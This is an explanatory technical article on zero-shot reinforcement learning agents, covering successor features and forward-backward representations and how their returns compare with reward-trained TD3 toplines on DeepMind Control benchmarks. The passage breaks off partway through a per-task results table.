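# How zero-shot reinforcement learning agents compare with agents trained for each reward

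## What is a zero-shot reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by collecting reward, a number that a designer assigns to situations according to how desirable they are. An agent usually learns for only one reward. A simulated walking robot trained to run, for example, has not learned to stand still or do a flip. If the designer finds that the reward was wrong or wants a different behaviour, the standard remedy is to train the robot again from scratch. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to avoid this retraining. The agent first learns about its environment without any reward, then produces a behaviour almost immediately when given a reward function. To see whether retraining is still needed, and how much reward is lost without it, researchers run the zero-shot agent and a reward-trained agent (one trained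 from the start on that single reward) on the same task and compare how much reward each collects.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define the problem in two phases. First the agent observes transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and condenses them into a compact representation. Then it receives a reward function and must produce a policy from that representation by elementary computation, with no planning or further learning. The reward may come as an explicit formula, which they count as strictly zero-shot, or as a modest number of scored states, which they call few-shot. Ideally the policy performs about as well as an agent trained on the same data with the rewards included, but the definition doesn't require this. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*,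 explicitly call a method zero-shot if adapting it to a reward requires no update of its neural networks, regardless of how well the resulting policy performs.

Some authors, such as Jeen (2024) in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, also use the term for agents that must cope, without practice, with an environment whose physics has changed. The two families of agent described below, successor features and forward-backward representations, address the narrower case where only the reward changes.

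With unlimited computing resources, one could list every possible reward function to some chosen precision, train an agent for each, and look up the right agent when asked. The difficulty is getting the same result from a single training run and a task description of fifty or a hundred numbers.

### States, policies and values

An environment, technically called a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action. Most of what follows uses a small environment with twelve positions in a ring, like the hours on a clock face, where the agent can step back, stay put or step forward.

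A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each state. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, and benchmark papers report its average over episodes. The theory uses a discounted version, in which a reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Q-function is the discounted return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

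$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

The later arguments rely almost entirely on one classical fact about Q-functions. If we compute the Q-function of any policy and form a new "greedy" policy that picks the action with the highest Q in every state, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. So if a policy is already greedy with respect to its own Q-function, this step cannot improve it, and the policy is optimal.

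### Separating the environment from the reward

The expected reward at a given moment is a sum over states: the probability of being in each state, times the reward there. Put that into the definition of $Q$, swap the order of the two sums, and the reward comes out on its own:

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s'),\qquad M^{\pi}(s,a,s')=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_{t+1}=s'\mid s,a,\pi).$$

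The quantity $M^{\pi}$ is the successor measure, the discounted amount of time that the agent will spend in each state. It depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward. In matrix form, the relation is $Q = Mr$. Touati and colleagues trace the idea to Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993. Jeen's thesis calls it a multi-step model because it summarizes all future states. A one-step model predicts only the next state, so a planner has to chain its predictions together again for every new reward.

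Suppose the policy on the clock face is "always step forward" and $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from position 0, the agent passes position 3 after three steps and again every twelve steps after that, so the entry of $M$ for position 3 is $0.9^2/(1-0.9^{12})\approx 1.13$. The entry for position 5 is about 0.91. A reward of 1 at position 3 therefore gives this policy a value of 1.13. If the designer then adds a penalty of 2 at position 5, the new value can be computed without running the agent again, as $1.13 - 2\times 0.91 \approx -0.70$.

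The successor measure $M$ describes a single policy, and a new reward usually requires a different one. Evaluating an existing policy on a new reward is easy, but finding the best policy for that reward requires the successor measures of many policies, including the best one. Both families of zero-shot agent address this by indexing a collection of policies by a vector $z$, so that the vector that encodes a reward also identifies the optimal policy for it.

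### Successor features

In a large environment, $M$ has far too many entries to store. Successor features require less storage. The designer chooses $d$ features of the state, $\varphi(s)\in\mathbb{R}^d$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s)=\varphi(s)^{\top}w$. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, suggest thinking of features as salient events, such as picking up an object, going through a door or knocking into something. Each weight is then how much the designer wants or dislikes that event. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) calls the list of weights, $w$, a task vector.

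The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted sum of the features that it will encounter:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\varphi(s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s,a,\pi\Big],\qquad\text{so that}\qquad Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w.$$

That is $Q=Mr$ again, with $d$ numbers in place of one per state.

Borsa and colleagues then extended this from one policy to a continuum of them. Every reward has an optimal policy, so one can label policies by rewards: $\pi_z$ is the policy meant for the reward $\varphi^{\top}z$. A single network $\psi(s,a,z)$ predicts the successor features of all of them, and the policies come from the network itself:

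$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a\ \psi(s,a,z)^{\top}z.$$

The vector $z$ does two jobs in this formula. Inside $\psi$ it selects whose future the network predicts, and outside it scores that future.

Training needs only recorded transitions. For each one the algorithm draws a random $z$ and adjusts the network so that $\psi(s,a,z)^{\top}z$ moves towards $\varphi(s')^{\top}z+\gamma\,\psi(s',\pi_z(s'),z)^{\top}z$, where $s'$ is the state that followed and the $\psi$ on the right is a slowly updated copy of the network. Touati and colleagues use this loss, and so does *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023). It amounts to ordinary Q-learning on an endless supply of invented rewards, none of which need be one that anybody will ask for. (When actions are continuous, as with joint torques, nobody can compute the arg max exactly, and a second network learns to approximate it.)

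When the real reward arrives, the agent fits it to the features by linear regression:

$$z_r=\arg\min_z\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[(r(s)-\varphi(s)^{\top}z)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\varphi\varphi^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\varphi\, r],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the data. Then it runs $\pi_{z_r}$. In the experiments of Touati and colleagues the task vector had 50 entries, or 100 in a maze, and outside the maze the regression used 10,000 scored states. No network changes during this step.

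The first optimality theorem, which Touati and colleagues credit to Borsa and colleagues, covers rewards that are exact weighted sums of the features. If $r=\varphi^{\top}w$ and $\psi$ is exact, then $z_r=w$ and $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for $r$. This is because $\varphi^{\top}z_r$ equals the reward, so $\psi(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r$ is the true Q-function of $\pi_{z_r}$. The policy is by definition greedy with respect to that same quantity, so it is greedy for its own Q-function and therefore optimal. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still starts from a reward linear in features and a network conditioned on an encoded policy.

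The theory of successor features does not specify how to choose the features $\varphi$. Any reward can be written as a linear function of the features if the reward itself is one of them, but this requires knowing the reward in advance. Early users of successor features built $\varphi$ by hand or learned it from tasks they already had. Without any tasks, the designer needs a separate criterion for learning $\varphi$.

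### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed that choice by approximating the successor measure directly. They train two networks, a forward one $F(s,a,z)$ and a backward one $B(s')$, both with $d$ outputs, so that

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,\mathrm{d}s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(\mathrm{d}s'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a\ F(s,a,z)^{\top}z.$$

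$F$ summarises where a policy leads from the current state, and $B$ summarises how a state is reached. Their product is large when $\pi_z$ visits $s'$ often relative to how common $s'$ is in the data.

Multiply both sides of the first formula by a reward and sum over states. The left side becomes the Q-function of $\pi_z$, and on the right everything that involves the reward collects into a single vector:

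$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,].$$

This holds for every $z$, including $z=z_r$, where the policy is again greedy for its own Q-function. The second optimality theorem is therefore that, if the factorisation is exact, the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for any bounded reward and $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r$ is the optimal Q-function. The task vector is now a plain average over data of each state's backward features multiplied by its reward.

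Some rewards do not need the average. For reaching a state $g$, the task vector is $z=B(g)$. Subtracting a multiple of other states' $B$ vectors makes the agent keep away from those states. Adding the $B$ vectors of two goals sends the agent to whichever is nearer, as happened in the mazes of Touati and Ollivier. The sum does not blend the two policies, because $F$ depends on $z$ in a non-linear way. Zheng and colleagues compare giving the agent a reward to prompting a language model, and agents that accept such prompts are called behavioural foundation models.

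The training loss has two parts. The first penalises any difference between the long-run prediction from a state and the discounted prediction from the state that followed it. The second raises $F^{\top}B$ for the state that the transition actually reached. Every transition reaches some state, so the networks can learn from all of them, unlike an agent that depends on a rare reward.

FB gets its features from the backward network. Touati and colleagues showed that if the factorisation is exact, $F$ contains the successor features of $\varphi=\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^{\top}]^{-1}B$, so a trained FB model could be read as a successor-feature model that learned its own $\varphi$. The converse does not hold, because features that are zero everywhere satisfy the successor-feature equations despite being useless, whereas $F=B=0$ does not satisfy the FB equation. Successor features therefore need a second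 objective to produce $\varphi$ (Touati and colleagues tried ten, from random networks to autoencoders), while FB trains everything on one objective.

### How far the guarantees reach

Most of the difference between the two theorems disappears in practice, even though the second covers any reward and the first covers only weighted sums of chosen features. A product of two $d$-dimensional networks has rank at most $d$, so it can match the successor measure exactly only if $d is large enough. Touati and Ollivier proved that in a finite environment an exact factorisation exists once $d$ is at least the number of state-action pairs. Zheng and colleagues proved that it cannot exist with a smaller $d$, and that continuous spaces require infinitely many dimensions, which no network has. With finite $d$, both families therefore guarantee optimal behaviour only for rewards in the span of $d$ features,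 $\varphi$ in one case and $B$ in the other.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) explains that a task vector of finite length cannot distinguish all reward functions, so some different rewards share the same vector and the same policy. For a reward outside the span, a well-trained agent acts optimally for the closest reward inside it, and how much performance this loses depends on the task. Ollivier shows that this substitution is still the best choice on average if rewards are white noise, meaning an independent random reward at every state. This assumes very little about the reward, and it doesn't describe a task like "run forward" particularly well.

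There is also a guarantee for approximate training, but the error must be very small for it to be useful. If the average error of $F^{\top}B$ is at most $\varepsilon$, Touati and Ollivier bound the loss in value by $3\varepsilon\,\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest reward in absolute size. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.033 or less. The successor measure of each state-action pair also adds up to 100, so the permitted error is roughly one part in 3,000. It seems unlikely that a network trained on a finite dataset is this accurate, so any good results in practice must be partly because the bound is pessimistic. Zheng and colleagues proved that whenever $d$ is too small, there are rewards for which the error in the predicted optimal Q-values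 is arbitrarily large, though this worst-case result tells us little about typical rewards.

Training may also not reach the solution that the theorem describes. $F$ defines the policies, the policies determine the successor measure, and $F$ has to fit that successor measure, so the target moves as the network learns. Zheng and colleagues found that the Banach fixed-point theorem, the usual tool for proving that such a process converges, does not apply to FB's update. Whether FB converges is therefore an open question in theory, and it sometimes had difficulty converging in their small test environments.

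### Reaching any point on a ring with two numbers

All this might suggest that a short task vector is hopeless. The clock face shows otherwise, at least for one kind of task. Suppose that the agent has to reach whichever position someone names. The obvious features are twelve indicators, one per position, and this does not scale. Touati and colleagues point out that on a ring of $n$ states two features are enough for all $n$ goals:

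$$\varphi(s)=\big(\cos(2\pi s/n),\ \sin(2\pi s/n)\big).$$

Let $n=12$, let the data cover the ring evenly, and let the reward be 1 at position $g$ and 0 elsewhere. The regression gives $z=\varphi(g)/6$, so the agent maximizes the reward $\varphi(s)^{\top}z=\tfrac16\cos(2\pi(s-g)/12)$, which is highest at $g$ and falls smoothly to its lowest value on the opposite side of the ring. This is a poor approximation of the original reward and retains only a sixth of its mean square. But the best policy for it is to take the shorter way to $g$ and stay there, since that keeps the agent as close to $g$ as possible at every step. The same policy is best for the original reward, so the agent loses no return.

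Touati and Ollivier give a forward-backward version that one can check by hand. Let $B(s)=\varphi(s)$ and $F(s,a,z)=\varphi(s+a)$, with $a$ equal to $-1$, $0$ or $+1$. Then for goal $g$

$$F(s,a,z)^{\top}z=\cos\!\big(2\pi(s+a-g)/n\big).$$

From position 0 with the goal at 3, the three actions score $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$, so the agent steps forward. At the goal, staying scores 1 and moving scores 0.87, so it stays. These scores are not discounted returns, and this $F$ and $B$ do not factorise the successor measure. An exact factorisation would need at least 36 dimensions, one for each pair of a position and an action. But the scores still rank the actions correctly, and the policy depends only on that ranking, so a policy can be good even when the Q-values have large errors.

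The trick also works on grids that wrap around at the edges. With a sine and a cosine for each direction, four features cover all 10,000 goals on a 100-by-100 grid. However, the trick fails for some rewards. If positions 3 and 9 of the clock, which face each other, have equal rewards, their feature vectors cancel. The task vector is then zero, as it would be with no reward, so it gives the agent no basis for choosing where to move.

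Not every pair of features works. In a two-dimensional maze, the coordinates $(x,y)$ describe the agent's position completely, but a weighted sum $ax+by$ always peaks at the edge of the maze, so no task vector can express "go to the middle". Touati and colleagues found that successor features built on such coordinates could not solve their maze tasks. Sines and cosines work on the ring because they are the main eigenfunctions of its graph Laplacian, roughly the patterns that vary most slowly as the agent moves. Theory gives reasons to expect FB training to find such features by itself, though Touati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise theorem connecting these features to the return on a given task.

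## How is a zero-shot return compared with a reward-trained one?

An agent on the clock face either takes the shorter way to its goal or doesn't, but a simulated robot is harder to grade. A return of 430 for running could be close to the best the robot's body allows or less than half of it. The usual way to find out is to train another agent on the running reward and compare the two returns. Researchers call the reward-trained agent's return the topline, and the zero-shot return divided by the topline is the normalised score. This score depends on the zero-shot agent, but also on which topline the experimenters chose, how they averaged over tasks, and how much they used the rewards along the way.

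### The robots and their rewards

Most comparisons use environments from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of physics simulations in which an agent moves a body. Touati and colleagues tested their agents on the first four environments in the table. The description of the fifth comes from Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces an FB variant called BREEZE. (This is a different group from Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach.)

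| Environment | Body | Numbers per state | Numbers per action | What the rewards ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Two-legged robot that moves in a plane | 24 | 6 | Stand: upright torso at a minimum height. Walk, run: forward speed as well. Flip: angular momentum |
| Cheetah | Two-legged runner that moves in a plane | 17 | 6 | Walk, run, and both backwards: speed in the right direction, up to a target |
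| Quadruped | Four-legged robot in three dimensions | 78 | 12 | Stand: upright torso. Walk, run: torso speed as well. Jump: height of the centre of mass |
| Maze | Point mass in four connected rooms | 4 | 2 | Reach one of 20 goals, five in each room |
| Jaco | Robot arm with six joints | 55 | 6 | Reach one of four target positions |

The first three environments give partial reward at almost every step, while Maze and Jaco have "sparse" rewards, meaning the agent gets nothing until it is near its target. Papers also choose different subsets of these environments. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* replaces Cheetah with Jaco, so its averages don't cover the same tasks as those of Touati and colleagues.

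Raw returns are not comparable between tasks, even for the same body. Cheetah's forward reward rises in proportion to speed up to 2 metres per second for walking and 10 for running. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns at most 1, so a Cheetah that always moves forward at 2 metres per second collects 1,000 for walking and 200 for running. The theoretical maximum of 1,000 is not a reliable reference either, because Cheetah starts from rest and has to accelerate, so it may be unable to reach that score. A reward-trained agent's return gives at least an estimate of what is attainable.

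### Data recorded without a reward

For a fair comparison, both agents should learn from the same experience. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExORL, a procedure and a set of recordings that allow this. An exploration algorithm first controls the robot without any task reward, by default for a million steps (1,000 episodes), and saves every transition. The experimenter then picks a reward function and labels each saved transition with its value. Finally, an agent learns from the labelled transitions offline, without any new interaction with the environment. Labelling takes little computation, so one recording of Walker can serve for standing, walking and running. A zero-shot agent trains on the same recording before anyone has labelled it.

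Yarats and colleagues used nine exploration methods. One picks actions at random. Three (ICM, Disagreement and RND) steer the agent towards situations that a predictive network gets wrong, two (APT and Proto) steer it towards covering as many different states as possible, and three (DIAYN, SMM and APS) train it to learn a set of distinct skills. The transitions saved from each method form a replay buffer named after that method. Touati and colleagues trained on larger versions of the RND, APS and Proto buffers, with 5 million transitions, or 10 million for Maze.

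Deliberate exploration did not always produce better data. For the Jaco arm, random actions gave a better buffer than any of the eight exploration algorithms, which moved the arm to positions outside the workspace, where there was no reward.

An agent trained offline estimates Q-values for actions that the buffer doesn't contain, and some of these estimates will be too high by chance. A policy that picks the highest Q-value will favour the overestimated actions, and since the agent never tries them, nothing corrects the errors. Conservative offline algorithms were the established remedy. CQL lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions, CRR imitates only the recorded actions that look good, and TD3+BC pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. Yarats and colleagues compared these three with plain TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control in which one network learns the Q-function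 and another learns to pick actions that maximise it. TD3 was designed for agents that interact with their environment and has no specific protection against overestimating unfamiliar actions.

Plain TD3 still usually beat all three on the exploratory buffers, while TD3+BC did best on data from an agent learning a single task. Across four Walker tasks, TD3 collected on average 106% more return after training on the Proto buffer than after training on the buffer of an agent that had learned to stand. On tasks that the recorded agent had not practised, a mixture with only a quarter exploratory data was almost as good as a purely exploratory buffer. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data reduce the number of actions for which the Q-function has to extrapolate.

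This result probably overstates how much conservatism hurts on exploratory data. Yarats and colleagues tuned the offline algorithms on task-directed data from Cheetah Run, where it makes sense to stay close to the recorded actions. TD3+BC is almost the same as TD3 when its pull towards those actions is weak enough, so tuning it on exploratory data would probably have removed at least part of its disadvantage. Even so, plain TD3 is a reasonable topline on ExORL.

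Other papers use different reward-trained baselines. D4RL, an older benchmark, consists mostly of data from agents that were pursuing the test task. In *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025) compare their FB agent on D4RL with IQL and XQL, two offline algorithms that they train on one task at a time with full access to its rewards. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* sets 100% at CQL's return, even on ExORL. On data from one explorer, Yarats and colleagues found that TD3 outperformed CQL at every buffer size they tried, from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. The same zero-shot agent would therefore probably get a higher percentage against CQL than against TD3, so percentages based on CQL and TD3 should not be ranked together.

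### Offline, online and best-of-several toplines

Touati and colleagues report two toplines, both using TD3. The offline topline is trained on the same replay buffer as the zero-shot agent, with task rewards added. The online topline interacts freely with the environment, so it collects its own data and can spend most of its time in states where the reward is high.

Only the offline topline holds the data constant, so the ratio to it measures how much return the zero-shot agent loses by learning before it knows the reward. Touati and colleagues also trained their zero-shot policies with TD3's safeguards (two value networks, using the lower estimate, and noise added to the actions), so the two agents share much of their learning algorithm as well.

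The ratio to the online topline mixes this loss with the limits of the buffer, as one can see by splitting it:

$$\frac{\text{zero-shot}}{\text{online TD3}}=\frac{\text{zero-shot}}{\text{offline TD3}}\times\frac{\text{offline TD3}}{\text{online TD3}}.$$

If a zero-shot agent reaches 80% of offline TD3's return, and offline TD3 reaches half of online TD3's, the agent reaches 40% of online TD3's return. The ratio of offline to online return varies widely between tasks. Yarats and colleagues found that offline training matched or exceeded online training at reaching with the Jaco arm and at swinging up a pole on a cart, but stayed well behind it on Cheetah Run, probably because the exploration data contained little fast running. A low score relative to online TD3 on running could therefore be due entirely to the data. The online comparison is still the relevant one for a designer who has a simulator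 and is deciding whether to retrain, since that designer can collect new data.

A third option is to train several reward-trained agents and keep the best. Training depends on random choices, such as the initial weights of the networks, so experimenters repeat it with different "seeds" to see how much the result varies. If returns over seeds follow a bell curve with mean 700 and standard deviation 100, the best of five will average about 816. A zero-shot agent with a mean return of 700 would score 86% against this topline, even though it does as well as a typical reward-trained agent. The best of several seeds is a sensible estimate of what the body can do, but it's an unfair way to compare two training methods unless both are judged by their best run.

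None of these toplines is an upper bound. If TD3 trains badly on a task or buffer, a zero-shot agent may score above 100%.

### From many tasks to one percentage

Papers usually reduce their results to a single number, which depends on whether they add up the returns before dividing or divide on each task and then average. For example, if reward-trained agents get returns of 900 and 200 on two tasks and a zero-shot agent gets 810 and 80, adding first gives $890/1100$, or 81%. Dividing first gives 90% and 40%, which average to 65%.

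The first figure, the ratio of means, weights each task by its topline, so an agent can fail badly at tasks with low returns and its overall score will hardly drop. The second, the mean of ratios, counts every task equally, which seems closer to what people want to know about an agent meant to handle any reward. However, it is more sensitive to noise where the topline is low. A change of 20 points in return changes the second task's score by 10 percentage points and the first task's by about 2.

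Touati and colleagues use the mean of ratios. They divide the zero-shot return by offline TD3's return separately for each task and buffer, then average over the tasks in each environment, then over environments. Maze therefore makes up a quarter of the total, as much as all four Walker tasks together. If an agent scored 80% on each of the twelve locomotion tasks and 40% in Maze, this method would give 70%, while counting Maze as one task among thirteen would give 77%. The first method weights environments equally and the second weights tasks equally, and I don't see a reason to call either wrong.

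Other papers report an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* does this for its scores across tasks. This keeps a few outlying runs from distorting the average, but when the scores come from different tasks, it can also hide a failure on one of them. For example, task scores of 95, 90, 85 and 20 have a mean of 72.5 and an interquartile mean of 87.5.

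Some percentages are calculated without a topline. In D4RL's Kitchen environment, a robot arm has to complete four subtasks, such as opening a microwave, and earns a reward for each. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues multiply the return by 25, so 100 means the arm completed all four. A score of 50 means it completed half of them, whether or not an agent trained on that reward would have done better.

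### A topline that fails

Dividing by offline TD3's return gives a useful score only if offline TD3 has learned something. On the Proto buffer, it performed poorly on all four Quadruped tasks, and Touati and colleagues note that dividing by a very low number pushed one of their successor-feature agents artificially high in the Proto ranking. This agent, whose features come from a network trained to predict the next state, had an average return of about 280 over the four tasks, compared with about 700 for the same method trained on the RND buffer.

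One such case can distort an average. If the topline is 100 and the zero-shot return is 150, the score is 150%, and averaging it with scores of 80% in three other environments gives 97.5%. The 81% average that Touati and colleagues report for FB includes the Proto buffer, so it is probably somewhat inflated too. However, FB collected less than the next-state agent on Proto Quadruped (about 220), so its average must have been inflated less.

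The low topline still gives information about the buffer's quality. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* uses offline TD3's performance in Maze as a proxy for data quality when choosing its buffers. The later BREEZE experiments also suggest that the Proto data explain the low topline, since all six zero-shot methods tested there had returns of only 185 to 389 on Proto Quadruped. Dividing by online TD3's return would avoid the inflation, because that return does not depend on the buffer, but the agents being compared would then have learned from different data. The safest option is to report the raw returns next to the percentages and to omit, or at least mark, any task on which the topline failed.

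### Choosing when to stop training

A zero-shot agent's return goes up and down during pretraining, so researchers have to choose which version to report. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues trained for a million steps and tested the agent every 10,000. They report the version with the highest average score across an environment's tasks, and say this follows earlier studies.

Choosing the best of the hundred versions uses the task rewards, so someone who had no rewards during pretraining could not do it. Testing all hundred on four tasks, with ten episodes per task, also takes 4,000 episodes of interaction with the environment, four times as many as ExORL's default recording contains. The networks are never trained on these rewards, so the agent still counts as zero-shot under the usual definition, but a user could not expect to get its reported score.

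Choosing the best version of a network raises the reported return more when training is less stable. If the scores fluctuated independently around a constant level of 650 with a standard deviation of 20, the best of a hundred would be about 700. Neighbouring versions are similar, so the real gain is probably smaller. The rule also selects one version for all tasks in an environment, which inflates returns less than selecting one for each task would. The BREEZE experiments apply the same rule to the baselines, so it should distort the ranking of methods less than the absolute returns. If anything, it favours methods whose scores fluctuate most during training. Dividing a best-version return from one paper by a final-version topline from another gives a misleading ratio.

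Settings such as learning rates and network sizes raise the same problem. Touati and colleagues adjusted theirs by hand while watching the returns on Walker with the RND buffer, so those results are a little less independent of the rewards than the Cheetah and Quadruped results. They then kept the settings fixed for all methods and tasks outside Maze, because tuning for each task would have come too close to training with the reward. BREEZE has several settings that differ by environment and buffer, and Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues chose two of the shared ones by comparing returns on Quadruped.

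### Reward labels at test time

A zero-shot agent needs information about the reward even though it isn't trained on it. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 states labeled with rewards to compute the task vector $z$ for a locomotion task, and *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* allows up to the same number. Cetin and colleagues also estimate $z$ from rewards at test time, but their variant does so in stages. The first part of $z$ describes the task coarsely, and the features used to estimate the next part depend on it.

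The 10,000 labels correspond to ten episodes of experience, and the effort of producing them depends on where they come from. A computer can produce them instantly if the reward is a formula, but a person who spent five seconds scoring each state would need about 14 hours. The states should also follow the distribution of the training data, because the formula for $z$ is an average over that distribution. The user therefore has to keep part of the buffer or something similar.

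Reward labels are less useful when rewards are sparse. If only one state in a thousand has a nonzero reward, 10,000 labels will include about ten nonzero ones, and the estimate of $z$ will be noisy. Touati and colleagues avoid this in Maze by computing $z$ directly from the goal, and Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues do the same for Jaco and Kitchen. The agent then needs no labels, but it is given the target's location, which a reward-trained agent usually has to work out from its rewards.

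The reward-trained agent still gets far more reward information. Offline TD3 learns from a buffer in which every transition has a reward label, which means 5 million labels for the locomotion tasks of Touati and colleagues. The zero-shot agent uses 10,000 labels, or 0.2% as many, and only after its networks have finished training.

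## How close do these agents come on DeepMind Control tasks?

The FB agent of Touati and colleagues collected on average 81% of the return of offline TD3, and 85% on the RND buffer alone. The best of their successor-feature agents averaged 74%. Results varied widely between tasks. On some tasks FB came within a few percent of the maximum possible return, and on one it collected less than half of what another zero-shot agent did from the same recording.

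### Eleven agents on the same data

Earlier tests of FB had covered only goal-reaching, in a few environments with discrete actions. Touati and colleagues tested FB and ten successor-feature agents on three replay buffers and 13 tasks, counting the average over the 20 Maze goals as one task. They ran each of the 403 combinations of agent, task and buffer with ten seeds. Since one zero-shot agent handles every task in its environment, they had to pretrain 1,240 agents.

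The eleven agents differ only in how they learn their features. All use the same network sizes and learning rate, and each trains for a million steps. During training, half of the task vectors are random directions, and the other half are the vectors for reaching a state picked at random from the buffer.

The shared settings may not suit every agent equally. Touati and colleagues tuned them on Walker, though they looked for a configuration that worked for all the methods. Walker is also the only environment where FB had the highest return averaged over the three buffers, so some of the other agents might come closer with their own settings.

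Despite the 19% shortfall, zero-shot agents take less total time to train when an environment has several tasks. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* reports that a reward-trained offline agent needs about four hours on one GPU for a single task, while an FB or successor-feature agent needs about four hours for all the tasks in an environment. The four Walker tasks would therefore take about 16 hours with reward-trained agents and about four with a zero-shot agent. For a single task, a zero-shot agent saves no training time, but it can be trained before the reward is known.

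### What the features learn

The table gives each agent's method for learning features and its average return over tasks and buffers, calculated from the published results of Touati and colleagues. Raw returns are comparable within a column because every agent in it faces the same tasks.

| Features | What the feature network learns to do | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
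| Forward-backward (FB) | Factorise the successor measures of many policies | 640 | 533 | 506 | 482 |
| Laplacian | Give consecutive states similar features and keep other states apart | 594 | 419 | 449 | 570 |
| Explorer's successor measure | Factorise the successor measure of the exploration policy only | 568 | 475 | 466 | 270 |
| Next state | Predict the next state from the features and the action | 589 | 447 | 529 | 10 |
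| Inverse dynamics | Guess which action led from one state to the next | 579 | 563 | 164 | 6 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruct the state from its features | 444 | 384 | 468 | 5 |
| Next features | Predict the features of the next state | 404 | 188 | 448 | 11 |
| Random | Nothing, since the network stays untrained | 225 | 311 | 534 | 16 |
| One-step factorisation | Factorise the probabilities of the next state | 439 | 152 | 306 | 584 |
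| Contrastive | Give states from the same stretch of a trajectory similar features | 112 | 147 | 153 | 256 |
| Diversity (APS buffer only) | Make different policies visit recognisably different states | 71 | 180 | 282 | 59 |

FB comes first on Walker, second on Cheetah and third on Quadruped and Maze. It ranks first overall because it doesn't do badly in any environment. The inverse-dynamics agent beats it on Cheetah but collects less than a third as much reward on Quadruped and almost none in Maze. The next-state agent also does well on all three robots but fails in Maze, as do all the agents whose features only have to encode or predict states.

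The performance of several other agents depends heavily on which exploration method collected the data. On Walker's walk task, the next-features agent scored 857 with the APS buffer but 30 with RND. In Maze, the contrastive agent scored 736 with RND but 12 with APS and 19 with Proto. Touati and colleagues conclude that only FB and the Laplacian agent perform consistently well across tasks and buffers. Someone who has no rewards during pretraining has no obvious way to tell that their agent is one of those that fail.

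The diversity features come from APS, the agent that also collected the APS buffer. APS explored well, since the other agents learned roughly as much from its buffer as from RND's, but it was one of the worst zero-shot agents. It has results for only one buffer because it can train only on data it collects itself.

The explorer's successor measure is the most similar of the ten to FB in design. Both factorise a successor measure, and the main difference is that FB does so for a whole family of policies, while this agent's features describe only the policy that recorded the data. FB scores higher in all four environments, by 9 to 13% on the robots and almost 80% in Maze. This is fairly good evidence that features should reflect what many policies would do, although the two agents also differ in other details of training.

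Touati and colleagues argue that the one-step factorisation gives the network little to learn from, because it looks only one step ahead and a robot's state hardly changes in that time. They illustrate the point with a ring. Suppose an agent steps forward or back at random on a ring of 100 positions. After one step, the three slowest-changing patterns keep 99.8%, 99.2% and 98.2% of their strength, so it is hard for a network to learn which matters most. Summed over the long run with $\gamma = 0.99$, their strengths are about 84, 56 and 36, which are much easier to rank. The argument fits the one-step agent's poor results on Cheetah and Quadruped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same agent had the highest return of all in Maze.

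### FB and Laplacian returns on every task

The next table gives the returns of the two consistent agents on each task, averaged over ten seeds.

| Environment | Task | FB, RND | Laplacian, RND | FB, APS | Laplacian, APS | FB, Proto | Laplacian, Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Stand | 890 | 836 | 822 | 895 | 902 | 937 |
| Walker | Walk | 760 | 748 | 817 | 386 | 917 | 883 |
| Walker | Flip | 578 | 569 | 413 | 454 | 507 | 548 |
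| Walker | Run | 388 | 299 | 346 | 289 | 336 | 280 |
| Cheetah | Walk | 827 | 330 | 844 | 900 | 908 | 722 |
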